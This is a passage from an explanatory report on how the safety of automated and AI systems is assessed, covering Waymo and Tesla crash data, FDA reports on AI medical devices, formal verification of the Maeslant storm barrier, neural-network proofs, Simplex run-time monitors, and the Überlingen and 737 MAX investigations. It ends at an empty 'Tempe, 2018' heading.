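Suppose a simulator reproduces every hazard except low sun reflected from a wet road. A hundred billion simulated miles without a crash would show that the car handles the other hazards, but would provide no evidence about the missing one. If nobody knows which hazards are missing, only real driving can put an upper bound on the risk from them, so the developer still needs 3/*p* miles of real driving.

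Simulation reduces the real-world test miles needed if engineers can show where it is accurate. If they can show that it is accurate for 95% of driving and identify the other 5%, they can run the road tests in those remaining conditions. About 14 million miles there without a death would give the same assurance about those conditions' contribution to the death rate as 275 million miles of ordinary driving. Showing that the simulator is accurate is hard because engineers have to compare it with reality in conditions they did not use to build it.

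Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the mistakes people make, but they provide little evidence about crashes that only a machine would cause, because records of human crashes don't include any.

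### What an independent check saves

Another way to reduce the burden is to require less of the software. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that safeguards outside the software and the correction of faults found in service can support a stronger safety claim than testing the software alone.

A hospital that uses a program to recommend drug doses might tolerate one harmful dose per million recommendations. If every wrong recommendation reaches a patient, the developer needs 3 million trials without an error. If a pharmacist independently catches 90% of the errors, the share that reaches patients, *m*, is 10%. The program may then make one error per 100,000 recommendations, so the developer needs only 300,000 error-free trials.

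Measuring how many errors the pharmacist catches takes far fewer test cases. If the hospital plants 29 errors and the pharmacist catches them all, it can be 95% confident that the pharmacist catches at least 90% of errors like those. If the pharmacist misses one, the hospital needs 46 planted errors for the same confidence. Because either test could mislead by chance, the two together support the combined claim with at least 90% confidence.

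A developer who assumes the 90% catch rate without measuring it can't rule out that the pharmacist catches nothing, and so must still run 3 million trials. If the pharmacist actually catches 40% of errors, six times as many harmful doses get through as the hospital agreed to accept, and the 300,000 trials of the program would not reveal this.

The planted errors also have to resemble the errors the program actually makes. A pharmacist may catch every tenfold overdose but miss doses that are wrong only for a patient with failing kidneys. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught far fewer than 90% of the errors, so 90% is not a safe default.

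### Driverless taxis and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The table shows crashes with any injury, regardless of fault.

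| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

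Waymo compiled these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal reports on driverless and test vehicles from several companies, dated July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents that weren't crashes, and crashes that happened off public roads or under manual control, which left 736 crashes. Many were trivial, because the companies then had to report almost any contact. The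 researchers read each description and kept the 159 crashes in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Over about 50 million miles, those cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often, though chance could explain the second difference. The cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The study included only three cyclist crashes and one pedestrian crash, too few to show whether the cars were safer for either group.

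The two analyses agree on the direction but use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the busy districts its taxis serve, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The choice of streets can greatly change the comparison. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about half the human rate instead of a tenth, though this is a rough figure because the injury definitions differ.

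Critics also dispute which human drivers Waymo's cars should be compared with. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, one research team argues that the fair comparison is with professional for-hire drivers, whom it considers 14 times safer than typical drivers. Waymo objected to the team's methods and to applying its results from one place to another. It also says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Comparing with professional drivers is reasonable for a city deciding whether to replace its taxis, but the average driver is the better comparison if the city expects people to leave their own cars at home.

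Injury figures are harder to interpret because Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people who could get hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six. Even a fleet with only two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard for ruling out luck. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Its total also combines many versions of the software, so years of good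 driving could make a dangerous recent update hard to detect.

The evidence is still strong that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than average drivers on city streets, but it doesn't apply to other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), researchers want the federal reports to record airbags and injuries the same way other crash databases do, which would spare them from having to read through the reports and guess.

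### Driver assistance in crash and insurance data

Cars that steer while a driver supervises are far more common than driverless taxis, but the evidence about them is weaker. Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if the driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Nobody outside the companies knows how many miles drivers cover with the system on, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the reports.

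Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2025, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles. But people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where all cars crash less per mile. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and found that freeway driving explained much of the apparent benefit. The two figures also cover different sets of crashes. In a 2024 investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla learned mainly of crashes in which airbags or similar restraints had deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

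Insurance data avoid some of these problems because an insurer has no stake in a carmaker's reputation and knows how many cars it covers. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of police reports and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. However, an insurer knows which cars have the system but usually not whether it was on. If drivers use it for only a small part of their mileage, a real benefit or harm could be too diluted to detect in the average.

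Waymo's results therefore don't show that supervised systems are safe. Waymo's cars have no driver, so their crash rate reflects the software's driving. A supervised system's crash rate also depends on the handover between software and driver and on the driver's attention, which experiments have shown to be unreliable.

### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA keeps a database of medical device reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. Doctors and patients can submit reports too. The FDA warns that nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

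David Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, dated 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Problems in how people used the device made up 7%, but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

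That last figure is suggestive for advisory systems, although it may partly reflect which problems get reported. A technician notices a corrupted image even if it harms no one, but a misunderstanding in a doctor's use of a program may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) looked at reports on roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. A device can have no reports because it works well, because few hospitals use it or because nobody connects its errors with what happens to patients, so a lack of reports does not show that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective, and they criticised its focus on individual malfunctions. A model that gradually becomes less accurate as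 a hospital's patients change may never malfunction in a way that anyone would report.

### What gets recorded

When a driverless car crashes, the company's report contains much of what an analyst needs. A June 2026 report, republished by The Machine Record as *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a Waymo waiting at a red light at 2:53 a.m. when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. It also confirms that the automated system was on. The company redacted the exact location and placed Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona, but a researcher can still tell what the car was doing and who was hurt.

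Such records depend on the company's honesty. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had been "less than truthful" about the event, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). But regulators knew that a crash had happened and could demand the evidence. Automated insulin pumps also keep records, storing each dose with the glucose readings that led to it.

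Bad advice seldom leaves comparable evidence. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the patient's file contains a normal report signed by the radiologist. When the cancer appears a year later, the hospital may review the radiologist's work without knowing what the program displayed, which version was running or whether the radiologist looked at its output first. The four cancers that the skin cancer program DERM missed at an English hospital were found only because dermatologists were checking the cases it discharged.

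A regulator who compares raw injury reports can mistake a difference in reporting for a difference in safety. Suppose an AI that drives and an AI that advises each cause 1,000 injuries, and regulators hear of 90% of the injuries from crashes but 5% of those from bad advice (both percentages are invented). They would count 900 injuries from the driving AI and 50 from the advising AI, and might conclude that the advising AI was 18 times safer.

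A supervised car may record when the system switched off, while the police report names the driver. If the software steers badly and the driver takes over two seconds before the crash, an analyst who counts only crashes with the system on at impact would blame the driver. NHTSA's 30-second window exists partly to catch such cases, but it also includes some in which the system played no part.

Weather services keep good records of their advice, so they know how often it was wrong. They know far less about what people did with it. If a family stays at home because a storm was predicted to miss their town, and they drown when it hits, officials record the deaths as drownings without linking them to the forecast.

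Hospitals could check diagnostic programs against what happened to patients, as weather services check forecasts against the weather. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the warnings of a widely used sepsis program with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts during 18% of all stays. They could make this comparison because the hospital had kept the program's scores. To learn how many patients the misses harmed, a hospital would also have to record what the staff saw and what they would have done without the program.

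## Mathematical proof and run-time limits

Testers can try only some of the situations a system will encounter. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, provided engineers can write down exactly how the system behaves and what it must do. Where they can't, as with most learned models, they can add a simpler component that overrides the system when it reaches a set limit. The Maeslant Barrier contains no AI, but its software moves a gate directly in response to a forecast, and engineers have applied mathematical methods to that software since the 1990s.

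### Why a computer decides

The barrier's owners preferred a computer because of the human error rate of one in 1,000. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) applies that rate to the whole task of deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) gives the design target for the whole barrier as at most one failure per 1,000 closures. A human controller's errors alone would have used up that allowance, leaving none for a broken pump or a power cut. The contractor therefore made the closing procedure fully automatic.

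The decision computer, known by its Dutch initials BOS, had its own stricter targets. Chaudron and colleagues report that it was allowed to fail to close the barrier at most once in 10,000 times and fail to open it at most once in 100,000. Opening mattered more because the Rhine keeps flowing behind the closed gates. If the water on the river side rises above the sea, it pushes the gates from the wrong direction and could destroy them. CGI, which now includes the company that built BOS, instead gives one in 100,000 as the limit for failing to close, so the published accounts disagree about which error had the stricter limit.

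### Z and Promela

The developers used formal methods, which describe software in a mathematical notation so that people and programs can check it for contradictions and gaps. The draft of IEC 61508 highly recommended them at integrity level 4, which was BOS's level.

They chose two notations, Z and Promela. Z uses set theory and logic to define what each function does, including the conditions that must hold before it runs and the result it must produce. Promela describes the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. A free tool called Spin can then search the possible orders for a deadlock, such as BOS waiting for a reply from the gate controls while they wait for BOS.

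Spin exposed significant errors and omissions in early designs, but the developers found more mistakes while translating the ordinary-language specification into mathematics than by checking the result. Writing in Z required them to specify what should happen in cases that a Dutch sentence could leave vague. Programmers and testers also stopped arguing about what a requirement meant.

The formal specification ran to 20,000 lines, but programmers wrote the 450,000 lines of code by hand, and nobody completely proved any of the code correct. Years later, Ken Madlener and colleagues (2010) compared the code that detects an excessive water level with its Z specification and found some discrepancies.

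Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues report in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that the developers of BOS never formalised the module containing the rules for closing the barrier. Few engineers in industry can now read Z or Promela, so a company hired to renovate BOS might not be able to reuse the parts that the developers did formalise.

Goorden and colleagues tried another approach on part of that module. They described what the equipment can do and what it must never do, and a program generated a controller that obeys every rule. At first they wrote a rule that BOS may flood the gates' docks only after the harbour control centre has confirmed its message. Experts on the barrier told them that if no confirmation arrives in time, BOS should instead give a warning and carry on. With the original rule, the program would have produced a controller guaranteed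 to wait for the harbour's reply, even if the message had been lost and the sea was rising.

### What the 2025 verification checked

BOS determines when the barrier closes, and a second system, BesW, carries out most of the movement. BesW runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and signals a third system when to push the gates into the river. In preparation for replacing the barrier's software, Beers, Booy and colleagues verified a model of BesW (*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, 2025).

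They translated the design document, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, into about 5,000 lines of the modelling language mCRL2. The model has roughly 500 trillion possible states. A program checked 40 properties against the model, each in under 40 minutes. One property was that BesW treats the opening of a dock door as finished if and only if at least two switches indicate that the door is open.

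Of the 40 properties, 36 held immediately. Three more held after the researchers corrected the wording or the model, including one that the barrier's experts had deliberately made false to test whether the method would detect it. The last could not be fixed because it described a function that was in an earlier design document but not in the current one.

The work also uncovered a fault in the design document. When some pumps break down, BesW could switch on more of the others than the electricity supply allows. A tester might never have tried that combination of failures, which would be most likely during a storm, when the pumps are working.

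The result applies to the model, which is simpler than the barrier. Beers and colleagues used a limited set of water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. They replaced precise timing with single actions, and calculations from many sensors with their possible results. They also assumed that BOS sends its commands in a sensible order. These simplifications made the check possible, but each leaves something for engineers to test by other means. The proof also does not cover mistakes that programmers might introduce when they turn the model into new code.

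### From one in 1,000 to one in ten

While researchers were improving the mathematics, the estimated reliability of the whole barrier was falling. Soon after delivery, experts at Rijkswaterstaat, the barrier's owner, doubted that it met its reliability target, and the agency ordered a new analysis.

| Figure | Chance of failing to close |
|---|---|
| Original design target | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reassessment in 2003 | About 1 in 10 |
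| Present legal limit | 1 in 100 |
| Fault tree examined in 2025, before counting rescue by people | 7 in 10 |

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the hundredfold gap between the design target and the 2003 estimate. First, the designers had used one failure probability for all the software, whereas the 2003 analysts assigned one to each software task. The lowest probability they could assign to a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. Second, the designers had assumed a standard of safety management that Rijkswaterstaat had not put in place. Both reasons concern the analysts' assumptions, so the gap does not imply that the barrier had deteriorated.

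Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach one in 1,000. A 2006 study found that a limit of one in 100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency adopted that limit. It also changed how it maintains the barrier and made formal plans for staff to repair faults during a closure. According to a parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the barrier fell short of even this looser limit in 2024, and Rijkswaterstaat fixed the most urgent problems that September.

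The last row of the table comes from Waasdorp's *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025). The fault tree leaves out repairs by staff that rescue a failing closure, which analysts add afterwards. To cut the chance of failure from 70% to the legal limit of 1%, staff would have to rescue about 69 of every 70 closures that would otherwise fail. On these figures, the barrier meets its limit only if people repair it very reliably, although the owners automated it because people were too unreliable.

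The 70% is probably too pessimistic. It depends heavily on the software that moves the dock doors, and analysts estimated that software's reliability with an outdated method. Moving the software up one reliability class cuts the total to 56%. Other entries in the tree are also suspect, because they give some components no chance of failure and treat others as certain to fail. Waasdorp estimates that events missing from the analysis, such as ageing parts and untested human repairs, could raise the official probability tenfold or cut it by up to half. With that much uncertainty, nobody can say confidently whether the barrier meets a limit of one in 100.

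### Closures in real storms

The barrier first closed for a storm in 2007 and did so again on 3 January 2018, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands closes all five storm surge barriers* (2018). Neither was a normal automatic closure. According to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, every closure before December 2023 was a test or happened because operators intervened.

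Storm Pia brought the first automatic closure at the normal threshold on 21 December 2023, 26 years after the barrier entered service. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the sequence:

- **01:00:** BOS paged the operating team, and it expected to close the barrier at 20:10.
- **12:10:** The port received a first warning.
- **18:30:** Signals at the barrier stopped shipping.
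- **20:10:** The gates floated out, exactly when BOS had planned.
- **21:30:** Both gates were on the river bed.
- **02:00:** The river had risen above the falling sea.
- **04:00:** The gates were afloat again, and ships were moving by 05:00.

The team's job was to step in if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but it never had to. The closure was a success, but even a barrier with a 70% chance of failing would close successfully about one time in three. Showing by closures alone that the barrier meets its limit would take about 300 closures without a failure. Storms are rare, and each annual test is expensive. WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil* announced that the 2026 test would block shipping for more than 15 hours.

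Closing the barrier also made it impossible to fully check the forecast that prompted the closure. The national water centre had predicted 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open, right at the threshold for closing it. Because the barrier was closed, the water there reached 2.44 metres. On the seaward side, at Hook of Holland, the forecast of 3.10 metres was 3 centimetres too low. Forecasts elsewhere were less accurate that night, and the one for Delfzijl, in the north, was 58 centimetres too high. An error of that size at Rotterdam could easily have changed the decision.

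### What a proof leaves to other evidence

Suppose engineers proved every line of BOS correct. If the forecast was 2.8 metres but the water was going to reach 3.2 metres, BOS would still keep the barrier open, as specified. Replacing the forecast with one from an AI model would not affect the proof, but it could make the barrier safer or more dangerous.

Sensors raise the same problem. Beers and colleagues proved that BesW waits for two switches to report an open dock door. If two switches jam in the open position, BesW will work as proved but treat a closed door as open. Engineers have to show separately that the switches work and that one cause, such as ice or salt, is unlikely to jam both.

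Machinery can fail however good the software is. In an invented example, a barrier is allowed to fail at most once in 100 closures. The forecast causes a failure once in 250 closures, the machinery once in 150 and the software once in 500, which adds up to about one in 79. A proof that removed every software failure would improve this only to about one in 94, which still breaks the limit.

A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Volk, Goorden and colleagues, in *STORM_SAFE Formal Methods*, describe a check of the Princess Marijke locks, a Dutch complex with its own flood barrier. The model satisfied all 53 requirements. But during the work, the researchers noticed that nobody had written a requirement to stop the barrier from moving in an emergency, and that a broken traffic light or water-level sensor could prevent it from closing. They found the missing requirement, which the proof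 could not reveal by itself, because formalising the others made them think about each case.

### Proofs about neural networks

A learned model has no written rules to check, but it computes its output by arithmetic, so researchers can prove things about that output. In many neural networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. A verification program can't try them one by one, so it calculates limits on the output for many combinations together and splits them only where it has to.

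For example, a network might have one input, *x*, between −1 and 2. Neuron A passes on *x* when *x* is positive, and neuron B passes on −*x* when *x* is negative. Otherwise, each gives zero. The output is their sum, and it must never exceed 2.5. Neuron A can reach 2 and neuron B can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 3, which is too high to prove that the output stays within the limit. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, B gives zero and the output is at most 2. If *x* is negative, A gives zero and the output is at most 1. The output therefore stays below 2.5 for every input in the range, including those nobody tested.

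Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to experimental collision-avoidance software for drones, which consisted of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that certain networks never advise the drone to carry on as it is when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For another property, they found an encounter in which a network gave advice it should not have given. Engineers can reproduce such a counterexample and repair the network.

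Verification programs have since become much faster. An annual competition for these programs had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025. Its problems have ranged from the small drone networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the properties researchers prove tend to be narrower for larger networks. They could prove a rule about a whole class of encounters for the drone software, whereas for an image classifier they usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not change its label.

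Even such a proof is hard to obtain for most pictures. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make these proofs easier and tested them on small photographs of ten kinds of object. When each pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, one network labelled 80% of the photographs correctly, and the researchers could prove for 63% that no such change would alter the correct label. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 53% and 35%. Making the network easier to verify also reduced its accuracy, which a carmaker might not accept.

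In a closed loop, a proof has to cover the process as well as the controller. In another annual competition, researchers verify a simulated cruise control that uses a 100-neuron network. They prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, from any starting position and speed within a narrow range. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but the proof still assumes that the network receives the true distance and speed and that the equations describe the car correctly.

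The main obstacle to proofs about camera-based systems is that nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels, and faster computers will not remove it. A proof that a network labels one photograph of a pedestrian the same way under slightly different lighting doesn't show that it will recognise the next pedestrian.

### The Simplex design

Engineers who can't prove a controller safe can sometimes prove that it will not be allowed to cause harm. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has four parts: an advanced controller that nobody has to trust, a simple back-up controller, a run-time monitor and a switch. They work in a repeating cycle:

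1. The advanced controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. The monitor predicts where that action could take the system before the next check, assuming the worst case.
3. If the back-up could still keep the system safe from there, the switch lets the action through.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the back-up at once.
5. The advanced controller gets control back only when the system is well inside the safe region, so that the two don't keep swapping.

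The safety argument works one step at a time. A state is recoverable if the back-up can keep the system safe when it takes over in that state. The system starts in a recoverable state. The monitor passes only actions that lead to another recoverable state, and the back-up keeps the system in recoverable states once it has control. The system therefore stays recoverable for as long as it runs, whatever the advanced controller proposes. Engineers have to prove this for the back-up, monitor and switch, which may together be a few hundred lines of code. The proof can leave out the advanced controller, which may be a network with millions of parameters.

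Sha (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller was new and sophisticated, and a second used the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The aircraft could fall back on the older laws if the new controller took it outside the region where they work.

### How early the monitor must act

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes take time *t* to respond and then slow the car at rate *a*, the distance it needs is:

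*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and 33.3 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore intervene by the time the obstacle is about 43 metres away.

That figure has no margin. The advanced controller might be accelerating the car at 2 metres per second squared when the monitor intervenes, and the car would keep accelerating until the brakes respond. It would then reach 21 metres per second and need 47 metres to stop. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks.

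Road conditions matter more. On a wet road, a car that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor set to 43 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 42 kilometres an hour, even though the monitor, switch and brakes all worked as designed. Engineers could set the limit at 60 metres in all weather, but then the monitor would often brake hard on dry roads when the advanced controller was about to slow down anyway, and a driver behind might not react in time. A better monitor would estimate the road's grip, but it would be more complicated and harder to prove correct.

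### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three patterns for limiting the harm an AI component can do. In the back-up pattern, a detector switches the system to a conventional function when it finds signs that the AI is failing or has received unfamiliar input. For example, when the camera picture becomes too dark, a factory robot might stop using a learned model to plan its movements and follow a slow, fixed path instead. The weakness of this pattern is that the detector can miss a failure, since a model can give a wrong output with high confidence for a picture that looks normal.

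In the supervision pattern, the AI stays in control, but a conventional function, the supervisor, keeps its output within limits. Engineers can prove that an insulin pump never exceeds a maximum hourly dose, for example, but choosing the right maximum is harder. If a patient needs 1 unit an hour and the limit is 3, a controller that gives 2 every hour stays within the limit while the patient's glucose falls. The supervisor therefore also has to account for the glucose level and the insulin already in the body. The Simplex design combines the two patterns, with a supervisor that checks each action and a back-up that can take over.

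A redundant system has several components do the same job, then compares or combines their answers. Networks trained on the same pictures tend to fail together, as separately written programs do. Suppose three networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If all three share just a tenth of their misses, a majority vote misses about one pedestrian in 10,000, more than 30 times as many as if the misses were independent. Using different sensors helps more than training a second network on the same camera images, because a radar and a camera have different blind spots.

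### When the monitor can't see or can't stop

All the calculations for the braking car assume that the monitor correctly measures the distance to the obstacle. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 10%, the monitor will intervene when the obstacle is 39 metres away, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 25 kilometres an hour. If the monitor relies on the same learned camera system as the controller and that system misses a pedestrian, the monitor will not intervene. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only obstacles that the monitor detects.

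A monitor is therefore easiest to trust when a simple sensor can measure the danger directly. A light curtain around a robot only has to detect a broken beam. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the ground and pulls up if the pilot doesn't. It has saved several pilots and doesn't need a camera to recognise a mountain, but it can't avoid a mast that isn't on the map.

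A back-up also needs a safe state to put the system in. An insulin pump has none, and the Maeslant Barrier's safe state changes during a storm. The sea floods Rotterdam if the barrier stays open, and the river can flood it if the barrier stays closed for too long. During Storm Pia, the river rose above the sea less than five hours after the gates reached the bottom. A back-up that closed the barrier whenever BOS failed would soon have to determine when to open it, which is much of what BOS does.

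The barrier relies on its staff as a last resort. Harold van Waveren, a senior flood-safety adviser, told EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) that the greatest risk is in the software, which is due for replacement, but that staff can ignore the software and close the barrier by hand.

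## Accident investigations

The safety argument for the Maeslant Barrier relies on staff to step in if the software fails, and many other safety arguments rely on people in the same way. Accident investigators reconstruct what the people and the system did when someone needed to step in. Their evidence comes from real emergencies, which researchers can't create for an experiment. Under the international rules for aircraft accidents, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, so investigators look for everything that made the accident possible and leave blame to the courts.

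### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. Both aircraft had collision-avoidance equipment, which follows written rules and contains no learned model. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

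The equipment was officially a back-up for air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operating manual ranked it below the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout.

The Tupolev's crew received two contradictory instructions within seconds. The controller in Zurich was working alone, and maintenance had put his radar into a reduced mode and disconnected his main telephone lines. He noticed late that the aircraft were converging and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the equipment instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. BFU's second-by-second timeline records one Tupolev pilot saying, "It says 'climb'", and another replying, "He is guiding us down." The Boeing's crew followed the equipment and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the equipment's first instruction.

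Safety depended on crews knowing whether to obey the controller or the onboard equipment, and that assumption failed. If both crews had followed the same one, the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. But the international rules were "incomplete and partially contradictory", according to the BFU findings that Aviation Safety Network reproduces. The controller also did not know what instructions the equipment had given the pilots. Seventeen months earlier, a similar contradiction had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide, and the rules had not changed.

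In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance equipment even when a controller orders something else. This gave the equipment much more authority over the decision. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when one aircraft isn't complying.

Besides the problem with the equipment's status, BFU found that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

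### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS followed written rules and, like the equipment at Überlingen, contained no learned model.

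Boeing designed MCAS to work in the background, making the 737 MAX handle like older 737s in unusual manoeuvres, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault within about three seconds and correct it.

MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor was about 21 degrees out. The false reading also set off several warnings, and the crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to The Jakarta Post (2019), its investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with industry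 guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", and that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond.

Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with an MCAS fault in normal flight, so it classed the fault as "major". It therefore had to show no more than one failure in 100,000 flight hours, rather than the one in a billion allowed for a catastrophic failure. If faults occurred at the "major" limit, crashes would stay within the catastrophic limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to correct the fault in time. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to do so and estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

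The evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots experienced the same fault in the same aircraft. After several nose-down movements, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. A third pilot was in the cockpit to help. The procedure could therefore work, but one success is weak evidence of how often it would.

The assumption was still wrong after pilots had been told about the fault. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to include the procedure in the flight manual. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

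In November 2020 the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors, activate only once for each high reading, and never push harder than a pilot could counteract with the control column. It also required simulator training. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the Indonesian findings confirmed the agency's oversight had been inadequate.

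### Tempe, 2018

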